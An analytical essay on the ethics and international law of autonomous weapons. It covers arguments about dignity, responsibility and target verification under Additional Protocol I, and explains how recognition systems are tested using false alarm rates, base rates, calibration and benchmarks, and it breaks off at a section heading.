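The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller replies in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that a weapon does not decide anything. Like Schmitt and Thurnher, he attributes the decision to the people behind the weapon. He argues that whoever chose the kinds of target decided to kill, and can have good reasons for doing so. Purves and his colleagues say that such a weapon is not inert, since armies would buy it to discriminate between targets as a soldier would.

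Heller's description fits a recogniser that compares scores with a threshold, but it leaves a difficulty about mistakes. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy armoured vehicles has a reason to destroy them, but no reason to destroy an ambulance that the weapon hits by mistake. The machine imagined here rarely makes such mistakes, though. When it hits a tank, the commander's reason applies to the crew about as well as an artillery officer's reason applies to the men in a trench.

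The example of the hate-filled soldier is also open to doubt. His motives reflect badly on him, but they may not make the shooting wrong. The invaders he kills are no worse off than those his decent comrade kills, and few of his fellow citizens would want him to let them through.

Purves and his colleagues accept the odd consequence that their objection counts against a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians but not against an ordinary mine, because only the first would choose whom to kill. They still think that mine might be better overall, because it would kill fewer civilians. They treat a machine's failure to act for the right reasons as a strong consideration that others can outweigh. Heller quotes their concession that cutting expected civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well be enough.

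The objection to machines making life-and-death decisions applies to attacks on a crewed tank but not on an uncrewed missile. It also doesn't apply to artillery fired at map coordinates, because the gunners have their own reasons for firing. Nor does it apply to a person who follows a machine's advice, unless his only reason for firing is the score on his screen.

### Respect and dignity

Sparrow begins his careful version of the argument from respect by conceding that critics underrate the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains. Besides submarine warfare, he points to military aircraft and air defences, which are relatively easy to tell from civilian equipment, and to tanks, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. In such settings a machine might be more reliable than a person. Sparrow accepts that, judged by results, the case for using it would be strong if it killed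 fewer noncombatants than soldiers would.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at the other "as a subject". A soldier who asks whether the man in his sights might be a noncombatant acknowledges that the man may have a right not to be attacked. If a machine picks the man as a target, it seems that nobody has related to him in this way.

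Sparrow sees the difficulty with this himself. Unless the robot is a moral agent, it is a tool, and the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people she means to kill. She doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away.

Sparrow therefore argues instead that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, yet people treat it as a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong hostility to giving robots a licence to kill. He concludes that if most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone shows contempt for a human life, then it does, whatever the officer intended.

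This explains how revulsion could be a moral reason and not merely a feeling, but it also makes the wrong depend on what people are used to. If the public got used to such weapons, using them would become less wrong, and an army could speed that up by using them. Sparrow can answer that conventions about corpses also vary while the duty to respect the dead does not, but then his conclusion holds only as long as the revulsion lasts.

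Christof Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, bases his argument on the rights to life and dignity, so he limits it to force against people. Drones took people away from the place where a weapon fires. Heyns says autonomous weapons would make people psychologically absent as well, because no person would make the on-the-spot decision to fire. Human Rights Watch also thinks autonomous weapons would violate dignity, which it regards as the basis of all human rights. It is concerned, too, that such weapons could frighten people away from protests. Article 36 wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, though it thinks such a ban would not address every urgent concern.

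It is harder to say what dignity requires towards an enemy soldier. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022) starts with civilians. Someone who programs a weapon to kill civilians uses them as mere means, but so does someone who bombs them to frighten their government into surrender, so the programmed weapon adds nothing to the wrong. Soldiers have no moral claim against being attacked in combat, and states already use them as instruments. Leveringhaus thinks supporters of the dignity argument still have to show what a soldier loses when a machine rather than a person kills him.

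Heller's main reply is that these arguments would also condemn much of modern war. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, pursues any submarine within its range. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet can't see anyone's face, and soldiers firing a barrage shell an area without aiming at anyone in particular. The people under attack usually can't tell whether a person or a machine launched the weapon.

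These comparisons are powerful, but a critic can accept that the older weapons are objectionable too. Sparrow notes that many people are uneasy about anonymous long-range killing and about landmines, and that comparing them with robots may only make people like the older weapons less. Heller says that states have used his examples for decades without significant ethical objection. That is plausible for torpedoes, but much less so for drone strikes on unidentified men whose behaviour fits a pattern, which are another of his examples. The dignity argument applies only to people, but any consistent reading of it also covers landmines and much shelling. A person who acts on a machine's advice satisfies it only if he considers the target as a person, which is hard to do from a list of coordinates.

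In *Fire and Forget* (2021), Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University, thinks, on the contrary, that dying at human hands can be worse, because the victim knows that the killer could take pity and won't. Being killed by a machine would be more like dying in a landslide. He also imagines a village that is about to be overrun and has only an automatic sentry gun to defend it. Surely, he thinks, the villagers should switch it on. Even if death by robot were bad in itself, it might be like pain, which people sometimes rightly accept or inflict to avoid something worse. But he concedes that an army may have reason to respect its enemy's own idea of dignity, even at some risk to itself.

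Defenders of autonomous weapons often count the weapons' lack of hatred as a virtue. *Crimes of Dispassion* questions this by looking at how people organised killing in colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide. The organisers classified people by certain characteristics and treated the resulting category as a disease. The killing was often dispassionate, and the organisers spread responsibility so widely that few people felt it. Autonomous weapons share some of this procedure. The parallel is much closer for weapons that sort people than for a torpedo that listens for submarines, which shares only the classifying. It is just as close for an office in which clerks approve names from a computer's list, so having a person give final approval does not answer the objection.

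### Due process

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, bases his objection on law. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) denies that the principle of distinction works like a sorting rule. Under Red Cross guidance, deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities requires judging whether the act is likely to do enough harm, whether it would do so directly, and whether the civilian intends it to help one side against the other. A man running down a street with a rifle may be joining an ambush or defending his family from looters, so someone has to interpret what he is doing.

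Due process gives a person in court the right to appeal to human understanding when questioning the rules or whether they fit the case. Asaro thinks human judgement is part of what justice is, so no level of performance would justify replacing it with a machine's. Even if a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, he would have soldiers use it only as an adviser. Kahn (2022) calls this view "Prohibitionism" and grants that its premises are intuitive, then explores an alternative.

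But war offers its victims very little process of any kind. A soldier shot from 300 metres has no chance to question the decision. Heller points out that soldiers may lawfully attack a uniformed enemy even while he sleeps, so recognising the uniform is enough unless he is surrendering or wounded. Asaro's argument is much stronger for civilians suspected of joining the fighting, and stronger still outside war. He also applies it to policing, border control and guarding prisoners.

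MacIntosh (2017) draws the opposite lesson from the comparison with law. He argues that because law and machines both work by rules, and engineers can build machines without human biases, people should automate the making, running and enforcing of law as far as they can. He thinks sending a robot into battle is much like sending a soldier there or a lawyer into court, since the sender does not directly control any of them. In his later paper he adds that a suitable machine might listen to a plea, or refer someone's case to a human. But Asaro holds that authority can be delegated only to those who can answer for what they do, as a soldier or a lawyer can and a robot cannot.

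Asaro counts mines as forerunners of the weapons he wants to ban. He is concerned with human lives, and he would let negotiators discuss exemptions for borderline systems such as missile defences. He requires an informed and considered human decision about the lives at stake in each use of force. An officer who orders fire on a map square has made a decision but may know almost nothing about who is there, so a good deal of shelling would fail this standard if it were read strictly. Some attacks in which a person approves each target would fail too. Asaro says that a poorly trained operator who watches a stream of designated targets and presses a button for each "may be no better than an automaton".

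### Being able not to shoot

A sentry who has decided to fire can still lower his rifle out of pity, or because the killing suddenly seems pointless. Leveringhaus has argued that an army loses this possibility when it replaces a person with a machine at the point where force is delivered, because nobody can then revise the decision to kill. Better accuracy does not answer this objection, since the sentry may be sparing a man he is entitled to shoot. Even so, Leveringhaus does not think the loss is enough to make autonomous weapons morally repugnant. He now objects to them mainly because they are unpredictable.

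MacIntosh replies with cases in which reconsidering would be harmful or impossible. A commander may understand the situation better when she launches a weapon than anyone will in the confusion that follows. Some weapons can't be reconsidered at all, since nobody can stop a bullet just before it hits. A radio link for recalling a weapon may also let the enemy take it over.

Some of MacIntosh's cases concern the people who do the killing. A soldier who has to kill a few people to save many may be traumatised, or may become more willing to do wrong later. MacIntosh also imagines several operators who, like a firing squad, each launch a drone at the same target. If each operator calls his drone back when he learns that it is likely to be the one that kills, the target may survive.

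He also considers an idea he finds in the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, that someone who faces the deed may learn that justice requires mercy. He replies that people can learn afterwards by studying film of the attack and talking to witnesses and relatives.

These cases show that a last chance to reconsider can do more harm than good. But they depend on MacIntosh's generous assumption that whoever launches the weapon is rational, has morally acceptable goals and has thought about its likely effects. The sentry's freedom to lower his rifle matters most when the person who gave the order meets none of these conditions. Learning from a dead man's relatives also comes too late to save him.

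The argument protects only people, because mercy does not apply to objects such as an empty boat. Like the argument about bound discretion, it counts heavily against mines and only slightly against shells. MacIntosh would accept landmines that decayed into something harmless, or that someone had arranged to disarm and collect after the war. A person acting on a machine's advice can still refuse if he has time.

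### Who answers for a wrongful death

In 2007 Sparrow gave an influential account of what philosophers call the responsibility gap. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills people it should have spared, in a way nobody could have predicted. It seems unfair to blame the manufacturer, the programmer or the commander, and pointless to blame the machine. If killing in war is permissible only when someone can be held responsible for it, it is wrong for armies to use such weapons. Purves and his colleagues pointed out that there would be a similar gap in praise when the machine did well, though this seems to worry people much less.

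Leveringhaus has four replies, some better than others. He points out that responsibility can be forward-looking, so an army could make someone responsible for supervising the weapon. That is true, but the problem was about weapons without a supervisor. He also says that the permission to kill may depend on the target, since someone responsible for an unjust threat may be liable to attack whether or not anybody can answer for the attack. This helps with rightful killings, but people worry about the responsibility gap because of wrongful ones.

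The third reply is much stronger. Those who send out an unpredictable weapon know it may do things they did not foresee, and they choose to impose that risk on whoever is in the area. They can be responsible for that choice even if they could not have predicted a particular death it causes.

Finally, Leveringhaus observes that states can pay for the harm they do. The United States compensated the victims of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and was charged with murdering seventeen civilians. But it could also put Bales on trial, and it is hard to believe that the payments alone would have satisfied anyone.

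Even if a machine were as reliable as a good soldier, some deaths would be nobody's fault, because the risk of using the machine was reasonable and it failed anyway. The same is true when a careful soldier makes an honest mistake. The remaining gap in responsibility is therefore fairly narrow, though a soldier can at least explain what he thought he saw.

This objection covers every kind of target, since someone should also answer for wrecking a hospital or bridge. It does not apply to shelling, where an officer chose the coordinates, or to mines as such, because the people who lay them know what will set them off. It may apply more strongly to a person who follows a machine's advice. Asaro notes that people hold someone less responsible for a decision made in a hurry or without the necessary information. He concludes that designing a system that puts its operators in that position is itself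 irresponsible.

### If the machine does better

Arkin asked only that robots improve on soldiers. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* adopts the same test, requiring machines to perform better than the average human soldier rather than be morally perfect. Heller thinks critics miss how low that standard may be and compare the machine with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his temper. He cites decades of psychological research on bias, fear and physical limits to argue that no such soldier exists, least of all in combat. He expects that machines will eventually obey the law of war better than people ever have. His evidence about human weakness shows that the standard is low, but not that any particular machine meets it.

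Sparrow thinks the test is wrong. Nobody could defend deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies kill three. People can refrain from such killings, so it is reasonable to demand that they always do. This argument is convincing for deliberate and negligent killing, but less so for honest errors, which even careful soldiers make and nobody can simply choose to avoid. Lowering the rate of those errors is an improvement because it spares people who would otherwise have died.

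Some writers add that the civilians at risk would choose the machine. Brian Williams has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which did far more damage. Sparrow replies that this preference is coerced consent, because the civilians can choose only who will endanger them. He is right that the preference does not excuse the attacker, but it is some evidence about which danger was smaller.

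MacIntosh proposes replacing the demand for human control with a demand for "meaningful moral control", which means that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about. He says anyone would choose a good robot that would not kill an innocent man over a bad person who would. This is probably true, but armies have more than these two options.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, has argued that there would be an obligation to use autonomous weapons if they proved superior to people. In 2011 Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, suggested that the duty to take precautions might require commanders to consider remote-controlled weapons or robots if these would harm fewer civilians. Heyns, despite his concern about dignity, also wrote that there could be an obligation to use robots that complied better with the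 law. Heller bases the obligation on the existing treaty duty of constant care.

The argument from outcomes applies to every kind of target and favours any weapon that does less harm, including a well-placed mine or an accurate shell. It is much weaker when the machine is only as good as a soldier. The machine's main benefit is then that it keeps the attacker's own troops out of danger. Strawser, who helped to write the right-reasons objection, has also argued that commanders should not expose soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. But remote control also keeps soldiers safe, and a person still decides. Asaro adds that remote control removes much of the fear and pressure that lead soldiers to make mistakes. So if the machine and the soldier are equally accurate, even a modest objection of principle is a good reason to keep a person making the decision.

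Cummings's conditional is hard to reject if the machine is clearly better than unaided soldiers, but it is easy to misapply. An army with such a recogniser can also use it to advise soldiers, so showing that the machine alone is superior requires comparing it with that combination. The duty would be to use whichever arrangement harms the fewest people who should be spared. MacIntosh expects the person to be the weak part of the combination in some cases, because people are slow and may overrule a machine that is right. He is surely correct about a missile seconds from a ship. For a pickup on a road, the answer depends on how often the recogniser is wrong in that setting and whether the person it advises notices the errors.

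## What the legal duty to verify a target requires

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a treaty that states adopted in 1977, places a duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must take every feasible step to check that their targets are military objectives, that the targets are not civilian or specially protected, as hospitals are, and that no other rule of the Protocol forbids the attack. Lawyers call this the duty of target verification. It is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the treaty.

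Suppose a commander launches a weapon that can circle over a district while it searches for enemy armoured vehicles. According to intelligence reports, four are there. A road-building firm also has twenty bulldozers and excavators working in the same streets. The commander does not know where any of these machines will be when the weapon arrives, so at launch she has no particular vehicle to check.

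### The settled part

An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank normally qualifies by its nature. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry troops to the front qualifies by its use, and only while the army is using it.

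Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. One draft of the treaty, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), would have required them to "ensure" it. Britain objected that this was unrealistic, and the negotiators settled on "everything feasible", meaning whatever is practicable given both humanitarian and military considerations. A commander may take into account the danger to a patrol sent for a closer look, or the other demands on her reconnaissance drones. If she does everything feasible and still hits a bulldozer, she has not breached this particular duty.

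At the negotiations, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could carry out such checks. State practice has since moved away from that view. The British manual makes anyone who "has any discretion in the way the attack is carried out" responsible for precautions, down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. A weapon cannot bear the duty, and Sari accepts that it binds people whatever equipment they use. The dispute is over how much of the checking they may delegate to a machine.

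### How much doubt is too much

The Protocol has two rules for cases of doubt. Under Article 50(1), attackers must treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether he is one. Under Article 52(3), they must presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is not being used for military action if they doubt whether it is. As worded, the second rule covers a bulldozer that may be digging trenches for the enemy. It fits less well when attackers are unsure whether a shape is a bulldozer or a tank, so the main safeguard in that case is the general duty to verify.

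States disagree about how much doubt is enough to stop an attack. The ICRC's 1987 commentary held that even slight doubt obliges attackers to seek more information, a standard that many lawyers reject as unrealistic in war. Britain's manual gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest belief in good faith and rules out mere speculation. Sari thinks the certainty required should depend on the military advantage at stake and the danger of a wrong identification, rather than being fixed at one level, which is a respectable reading although no treaty contains it.

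If a weapon uses a recogniser, somebody has to turn these phrases into a number. In an invented example, the recogniser on the weapon over the district reports nine in ten of the armoured vehicles it sees, and wrongly reports one in ten of the construction machines. If it sees all four vehicles and all 20 machines once, it will on average make 3.6 correct reports and 2 false ones, so about 64 per cent of its reports will be right. This might satisfy the Norwegian test but would hardly satisfy the French one. If the firm had 100 machines at work, only about 26 per cent of the reports would be right, even with the same software.

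Suppose engineers then raise the decision threshold until the recogniser reports only seven in ten armoured vehicles and one in a hundred construction machines. With twenty such machines in the district, about 93 per cent of its reports will be right. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also decides how much doubt the army will tolerate in that district.

Sari argues that a weapon gives effect to the presumptions if it holds fire whenever its confidence in a match is too low. This works when doubt lowers the confidence score, but not when the recogniser classifies an excavator as a tank with high confidence.

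### Four elements of verification

Sari divides verification into four elements:

1. Gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings.
2. Assessing how reliable that information is.
3. Legal characterisation, which means deciding whether the facts make the thing a military objective that the attacker may lawfully attack.
4. Individuation, which means confirming that the thing about to be hit is the one to which the other three steps relate.

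The treaty expressly mentions only the legal characterisation. Sari infers the rest from the ordinary meaning of "verify", the drafting history and military manuals. The American manual, for example, begins its list of feasible precautions with a review of how accurate and reliable the information is.

Sari's argument rests mainly on individuation, the requirement that attackers consider the particular target and not only its category. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. War crimes judges have taken a similar view of attacks by human gunners. When the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none. In Dragomir Milošević's appeal, the judges would not infer that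 attacks were lawful from the character of the zone where they took place. Both cases support this requirement well, but neither involved a weapon that finds its own target. Sari extends the requirement to such weapons himself.

He then compares the four elements with NATO's targeting cycle. A board decides whether a target is lawful from a folder of intelligence, perhaps weeks before the attack. In an example from the British manual, an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere. Only positive identification, just before the attack, checks the intelligence against the object about to be destroyed.

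So Sari concludes that the duty continues until the particular target has been identified. If the weapon identifies the target, it does so after launch, which means the commander cannot have completed her duty at launch.

### Two weapons compared

Sari describes two idealised weapons, each modelled on an Israeli system, to show who does what. The first resembles the Harpy, which flies to an area chosen in advance, searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on any that match. Nobody needs to know beforehand where the radar is.

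The second resembles the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with automatic target recognition. In normal use, a pilot chooses the type of target and assigns each bomb a specific target. Sari imagines a more independent version that searches an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns without being given their locations.

| Element | Weapon modelled on the Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
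|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Shared: people build the library, the weapon senses signals in the area | Shared: people supply target profiles, the weapon searches and detects candidates |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required certainty, the weapon tests each match against it | The same, but the match depends on learned features |
| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon alters its own profiles |
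| Individuation | The weapon, by matching a radar's signal | The weapon, by classifying, ranking, tracking and confirming |

The machine decides more in the second case, even where the table's entries are similar. A hostile radar is defined by the signal it emits, so recognising the signal leaves little else to judge. The bomb has to infer from shape and appearance that a vehicle is a self-propelled gun, and it may learn to rely on poor features. It also has to track the chosen vehicle until impact, or it may hit something else. If it could adjust its own profiles or its required level of certainty, it would begin to change the legal decision that people had made for it.

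Sari is probably too quick to treat the legal characterisation as finished before launch. By definition, whether an object is a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time, and destroying an abandoned tank may offer no advantage. A tank's crew may also climb out and surrender. These changes hardly matter for a radar that is transmitting, but an armoured vehicle can sit empty in a street for a week.

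Proportionality raises a similar problem, which Sari describes clearly. Nobody can estimate the civilian harm from hitting a vehicle without knowing which vehicle it is and what is beside it. He sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its sensor data back to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, which he thinks is beyond present AI. Or its makers can program it to break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, which makes it much less useful.

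### The Red Cross's position

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the rules on attack presuppose human judgement about a particular situation. On this view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective, and cannot delegate that determination. Since an autonomous weapon acts without anyone intervening after activation, they must make it before activating the weapon.

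The user must therefore be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the search area and at any time while the weapon is active. She must also allow for changes she could reasonably foresee. To support its view of when an attack by such a weapon begins, the ICRC cites a 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the time someone lays the mine. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree on this point, so its view here is also an interpretation and not settled law.

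Sari replies that the ICRC's position is untenable. When an autonomous weapon that chooses its own target is activated, no particular target exists yet, so nobody can verify it. If only people may verify targets, no such weapon could ever be lawful. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept that conclusion because they argue that automated systems cannot exercise the discretion that the law of war requires. The ICRC and most states do not accept it.

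Sari gives too little weight to one way of meeting the duty. If a commander knows that only enemy tanks can trigger the weapon in a closed valley during the next ten minutes, she has in effect checked every possible target, even though she doesn't know which tank it will hit. But commanders rarely know this much about a place where people live, which is why the ICRC calls for strict limits on area, time and type of target. It prefers targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, because their status changes least. In August 2026 it asked treaty negotiators to restore a restriction to such targets that was no longer in their draft (*Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

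The two sides are also closer on what happens after launch than Sari's criticism suggests. The ICRC wants users to be able to cancel an attack, and wants attackers to keep collecting information during it where feasible. It says that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions, and it does not accept the machine's match as the legal determination.

Sari answers that nothing in Article 57 reserves verification to people. He adds that the French text, "ceux qui", is not confined to natural persons. This point is weak, because any others the phrase covered in 1977 were presumably states and armed forces. His better argument is that matching a signal to a library at a set level of confidence is already part of verification, and that it is hard to say whether this task is technical or legal.

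He does limit delegation. Where people can feasibly check the target, and would do so with more confidence than the machine, the duty requires them to take part, other things being equal. But if the delay would destroy the military advantage, he thinks an army may delegate all four elements, provided the machine can verify well enough and the benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. This is the most far-reaching claim in his paper, and the one governments are most likely to resist.

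### Attacks and weapons

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood argues that the rule of distinction mainly governs attacks, not weapons. He thinks it can forbid using a particular autonomous weapon in a particular place but cannot support a blanket ban. He also points out that most autonomous weapons are built to destroy equipment such as missiles and aircraft, which is largely a matter of recognising objects, in reply to some critics who say that no machine can tell soldiers from civilians.

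Wood is right that existing law contains no blanket ban, and the ICRC does not claim otherwise. But the law does ban weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited. The ICRC includes among these any weapon whose behaviour its users cannot understand or predict, and compares using one to firing blind. Wood asks whether a weapon is predictable enough for the particular mission.

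Wood's boldest example is an enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians work. He supposes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because its recogniser sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone and must choose it over the bomb.

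It is hard to prefer the bomb, but Wood's legal explanation is less secure than his arithmetic. He says the attacker directs the drone at the command centre, so the cleaner with the mop dies incidentally, as he would have under the bomb. If the duty to verify applies to each thing the weapon singles out, as Sari argues, the cleaner is himself a target that somebody should have verified. Wood can treat the cleaner's death as incidental only by describing the building as the target.

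Wood also stresses that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so a pilot need not examine a wounded enemy as closely as an infantryman standing over him must. This is reasonable for pilots, but the rule should not reward an army for choosing the weapon that gathers the least information. The ICRC guards against this by insisting that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse the attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible.

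Wood also thinks machines can reliably recognise the usual signs of surrender, but the ICRC notes that states do not agree even on what the white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate.

### The weapon over the district

The commander with four armoured vehicles to find and twenty construction machines in the way would get different advice from each of them.

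On the ICRC's reading, she should not launch as things stand. Its examples of indiscriminate attacks include almost the same case, in which someone activates a weapon against a type of military vehicle, such as a troop carrier, when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. She could narrow the search to a road outside the town, or wait until the firm has moved its machines away. She would still have to consider who might be near the tanks, and keep a way to recall the weapon.

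Sari's reading allows her to launch before verification is finished, as long as a competent person or machine finishes it. A recogniser that is right 64 per cent of the time would probably not be competent enough. If she has a radio link and a few minutes, someone who can tell an excavator from a tank ought to look at the picture. Somebody, or the weapon, must also check whether the tank is parked beside a school.

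Wood discusses a very similar case, in which an anti-tank weapon may strike heavy construction vehicles. He says this possibility does not by itself make the attack unlawful. The attack may be lawful if destroying the armour is critical, no more discriminating weapon is available and the danger to civilians is not excessive. If the tanks are about to overrun a town and the alternative is an artillery barrage, the attacker may have to use the weapon. She should wait if the tanks are idle and the road crew will leave at six.

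Wood's answer is too permissive if it treats harm to the excavator driver as incidental. Unlike the command centre, the district is not a military objective, so a weapon that selects him is not aimed at any larger lawful target. The ICRC's answer depends on what the commander can "reasonably" expect. With the first threshold she should expect two false reports, and launching looks indefensible except perhaps in an emergency. With the higher one, if the errors are independent, there is about an 18 per cent chance of at least one false report, and lawyers could argue either side. They would first need to know where the figure of one in a hundred came from and whether the machines in the tests resembled those on this road.

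## What tests of recognition systems show

A developer might claim that its recogniser wrongly reports only one construction machine in a hundred. Testers get such a figure by running the software on pictures of objects they have already identified and counting how often its answers differ from theirs.

*ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, gives three basic measures, all still in use. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the recogniser reports. The false alarm rate, in its simplest version, is the share of other objects that the recogniser wrongly reports as targets. The confusion matrix is a table with the true classes down the side and the recogniser's answers along the top, so a reader can see which classes the recogniser mistakes for which others.

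### Ten tanks among a thousand other vehicles

In an invented example, a recogniser has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2 per cent. It searches a district that holds 10 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles. On average its confusion matrix will look like this:

| What is there | Reported as a tank | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tanks | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 other vehicles | 20 | 980 |

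Only 9.5 of the 29.5 reports, or about 32 per cent, are right. About two in three are wrong, though a commander who hears "2 per cent false alarms" might expect only one in fifty to be. This happens because the other vehicles outnumber the tanks so heavily that the small fraction mistaken for tanks is larger than the total number of tanks.

If the same district held 100 tanks, the recogniser would make 95 correct reports and 20 false ones, so about 83 per cent of its reports would be right. A commander therefore can't judge how far to trust a report from laboratory figures alone. She also needs a rough idea of how many tanks are in the district, which has to come from intelligence.

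Overall accuracy, the figure that developers most often quote, can mislead even more. In the table, the recogniser classifies 989.5 of the 1,010 vehicles correctly, or 98 per cent, but a program that never reported anything would be correct for 99 per cent.

Establishing a low false alarm rate also takes a lot of testing. If a recogniser makes no mistakes on 300 excavators, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that its false alarm rate is below about 1 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.2 per cent would take about 1,500 excavators without a mistake, and 1,500 pictures of the same excavator would not be enough. A National Academies study for the US Air Force concluded that a system's users, as much as its developers and testers, determine how much testing is enough.

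### Whose risk the threshold settles

Testers can repeat the count at every possible decision threshold and plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate. Engineers call the result a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. A better recogniser has a higher curve, because it finds more targets for the same rate of false alarms. Here are three points for the invented recogniser, in the district with 10 tanks:

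| Threshold | Tanks reported | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Middle | 9.5 | 20 | 32% |
| High | 8 | 2 | 80% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds another 1.5 tanks and adds 18 false reports, or 12 for each extra tank. If a weapon attacks everything it reports, choosing the middle setting means accepting attacks on 12 other vehicles for each additional tank destroyed. Soldiers in the tanks' path have good reason to want the middle setting, and the drivers of the other vehicles have good reason to want the high one. The curve shows how many tanks are found and how many false reports are made at each setting, but whose risk to accept is a moral choice, and usually only the soldiers' side has a say in it.

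Choosing a threshold is easier if the reports go to an analyst. A false report then takes a few minutes of her time, and a low threshold may be sensible, provided she catches the mistakes. Experiments on people are needed to test whether they do. The number of reports also matters. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the Pentagon's Maven system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it incorporated large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. If one in ten were wrong (a hypothetical rate), analysts would have to catch 500 mistakes a day instead of 100.

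### Confidence and the Air Force trial

A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. To test this, testers take all the reports it gave about 90 per cent confidence and check whether about 90 per cent of them are right. Any rule for holding fire at low confidence depends on good calibration.

Calibration can fail when the mix of vehicles changes, even if each vehicle looks exactly as it did in the tests. Suppose developers test the invented recogniser, at its middle threshold, on 500 tanks and 500 other vehicles. About 98 per cent of its reports will be right, and they adjust its confidence to match. Over the district with 10 tanks, it will still report with about 98 per cent confidence, but only 32 per cent of its reports will be right.

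The best-known military case is a trial of an experimental US Air Force targeting program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, listed in the news digest of Air & Space Forces Magazine in December 2021, reports an account of the trial by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The developers first gave the program data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then data from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson, who blamed the training data, said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90 per cent of the time.

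If the figures are accurate, someone who relied on the program's confidence would have expected 10 mistakes in 100 answers and got about 75. But they come from a general's spoken summary, with no published test report to support it. He didn't say how many pictures the program was tested on. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. Military Times has since described the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", which goes beyond what Simpson described. The trial is good evidence that such a failure can happen, but not of how often it does.

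### A benchmark from the 1990s

Much of the public evidence on recognising military vehicles comes from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and in bad weather. The standard benchmark is MSTAR, a set of pictures that two American military research agencies released in the 1990s. It covers ten types of vehicle, including tanks, troop carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer. Each picture shows a single vehicle in the middle, standing on grass.

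*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes the standard test, in which researchers train a recogniser on images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Neural networks now identify about 99 per cent of the test images correctly. Harder versions use angles of 30 or 45 degrees, different variants of the same vehicle, or added noise.

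The standard task is very narrow. The recogniser doesn't have to find the vehicle, the view is almost the same as in training, and the right answer is always one of the ten types it was trained to recognise. Researchers have devised so many harder tests of their own that, according to *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, most published methods could not be compared directly.

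Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies in the field still relied on MSTAR. The team, at China's National University of Defense Technology, spent nearly two years building a larger replacement that shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place, from four depression angles.

### With the vehicle removed

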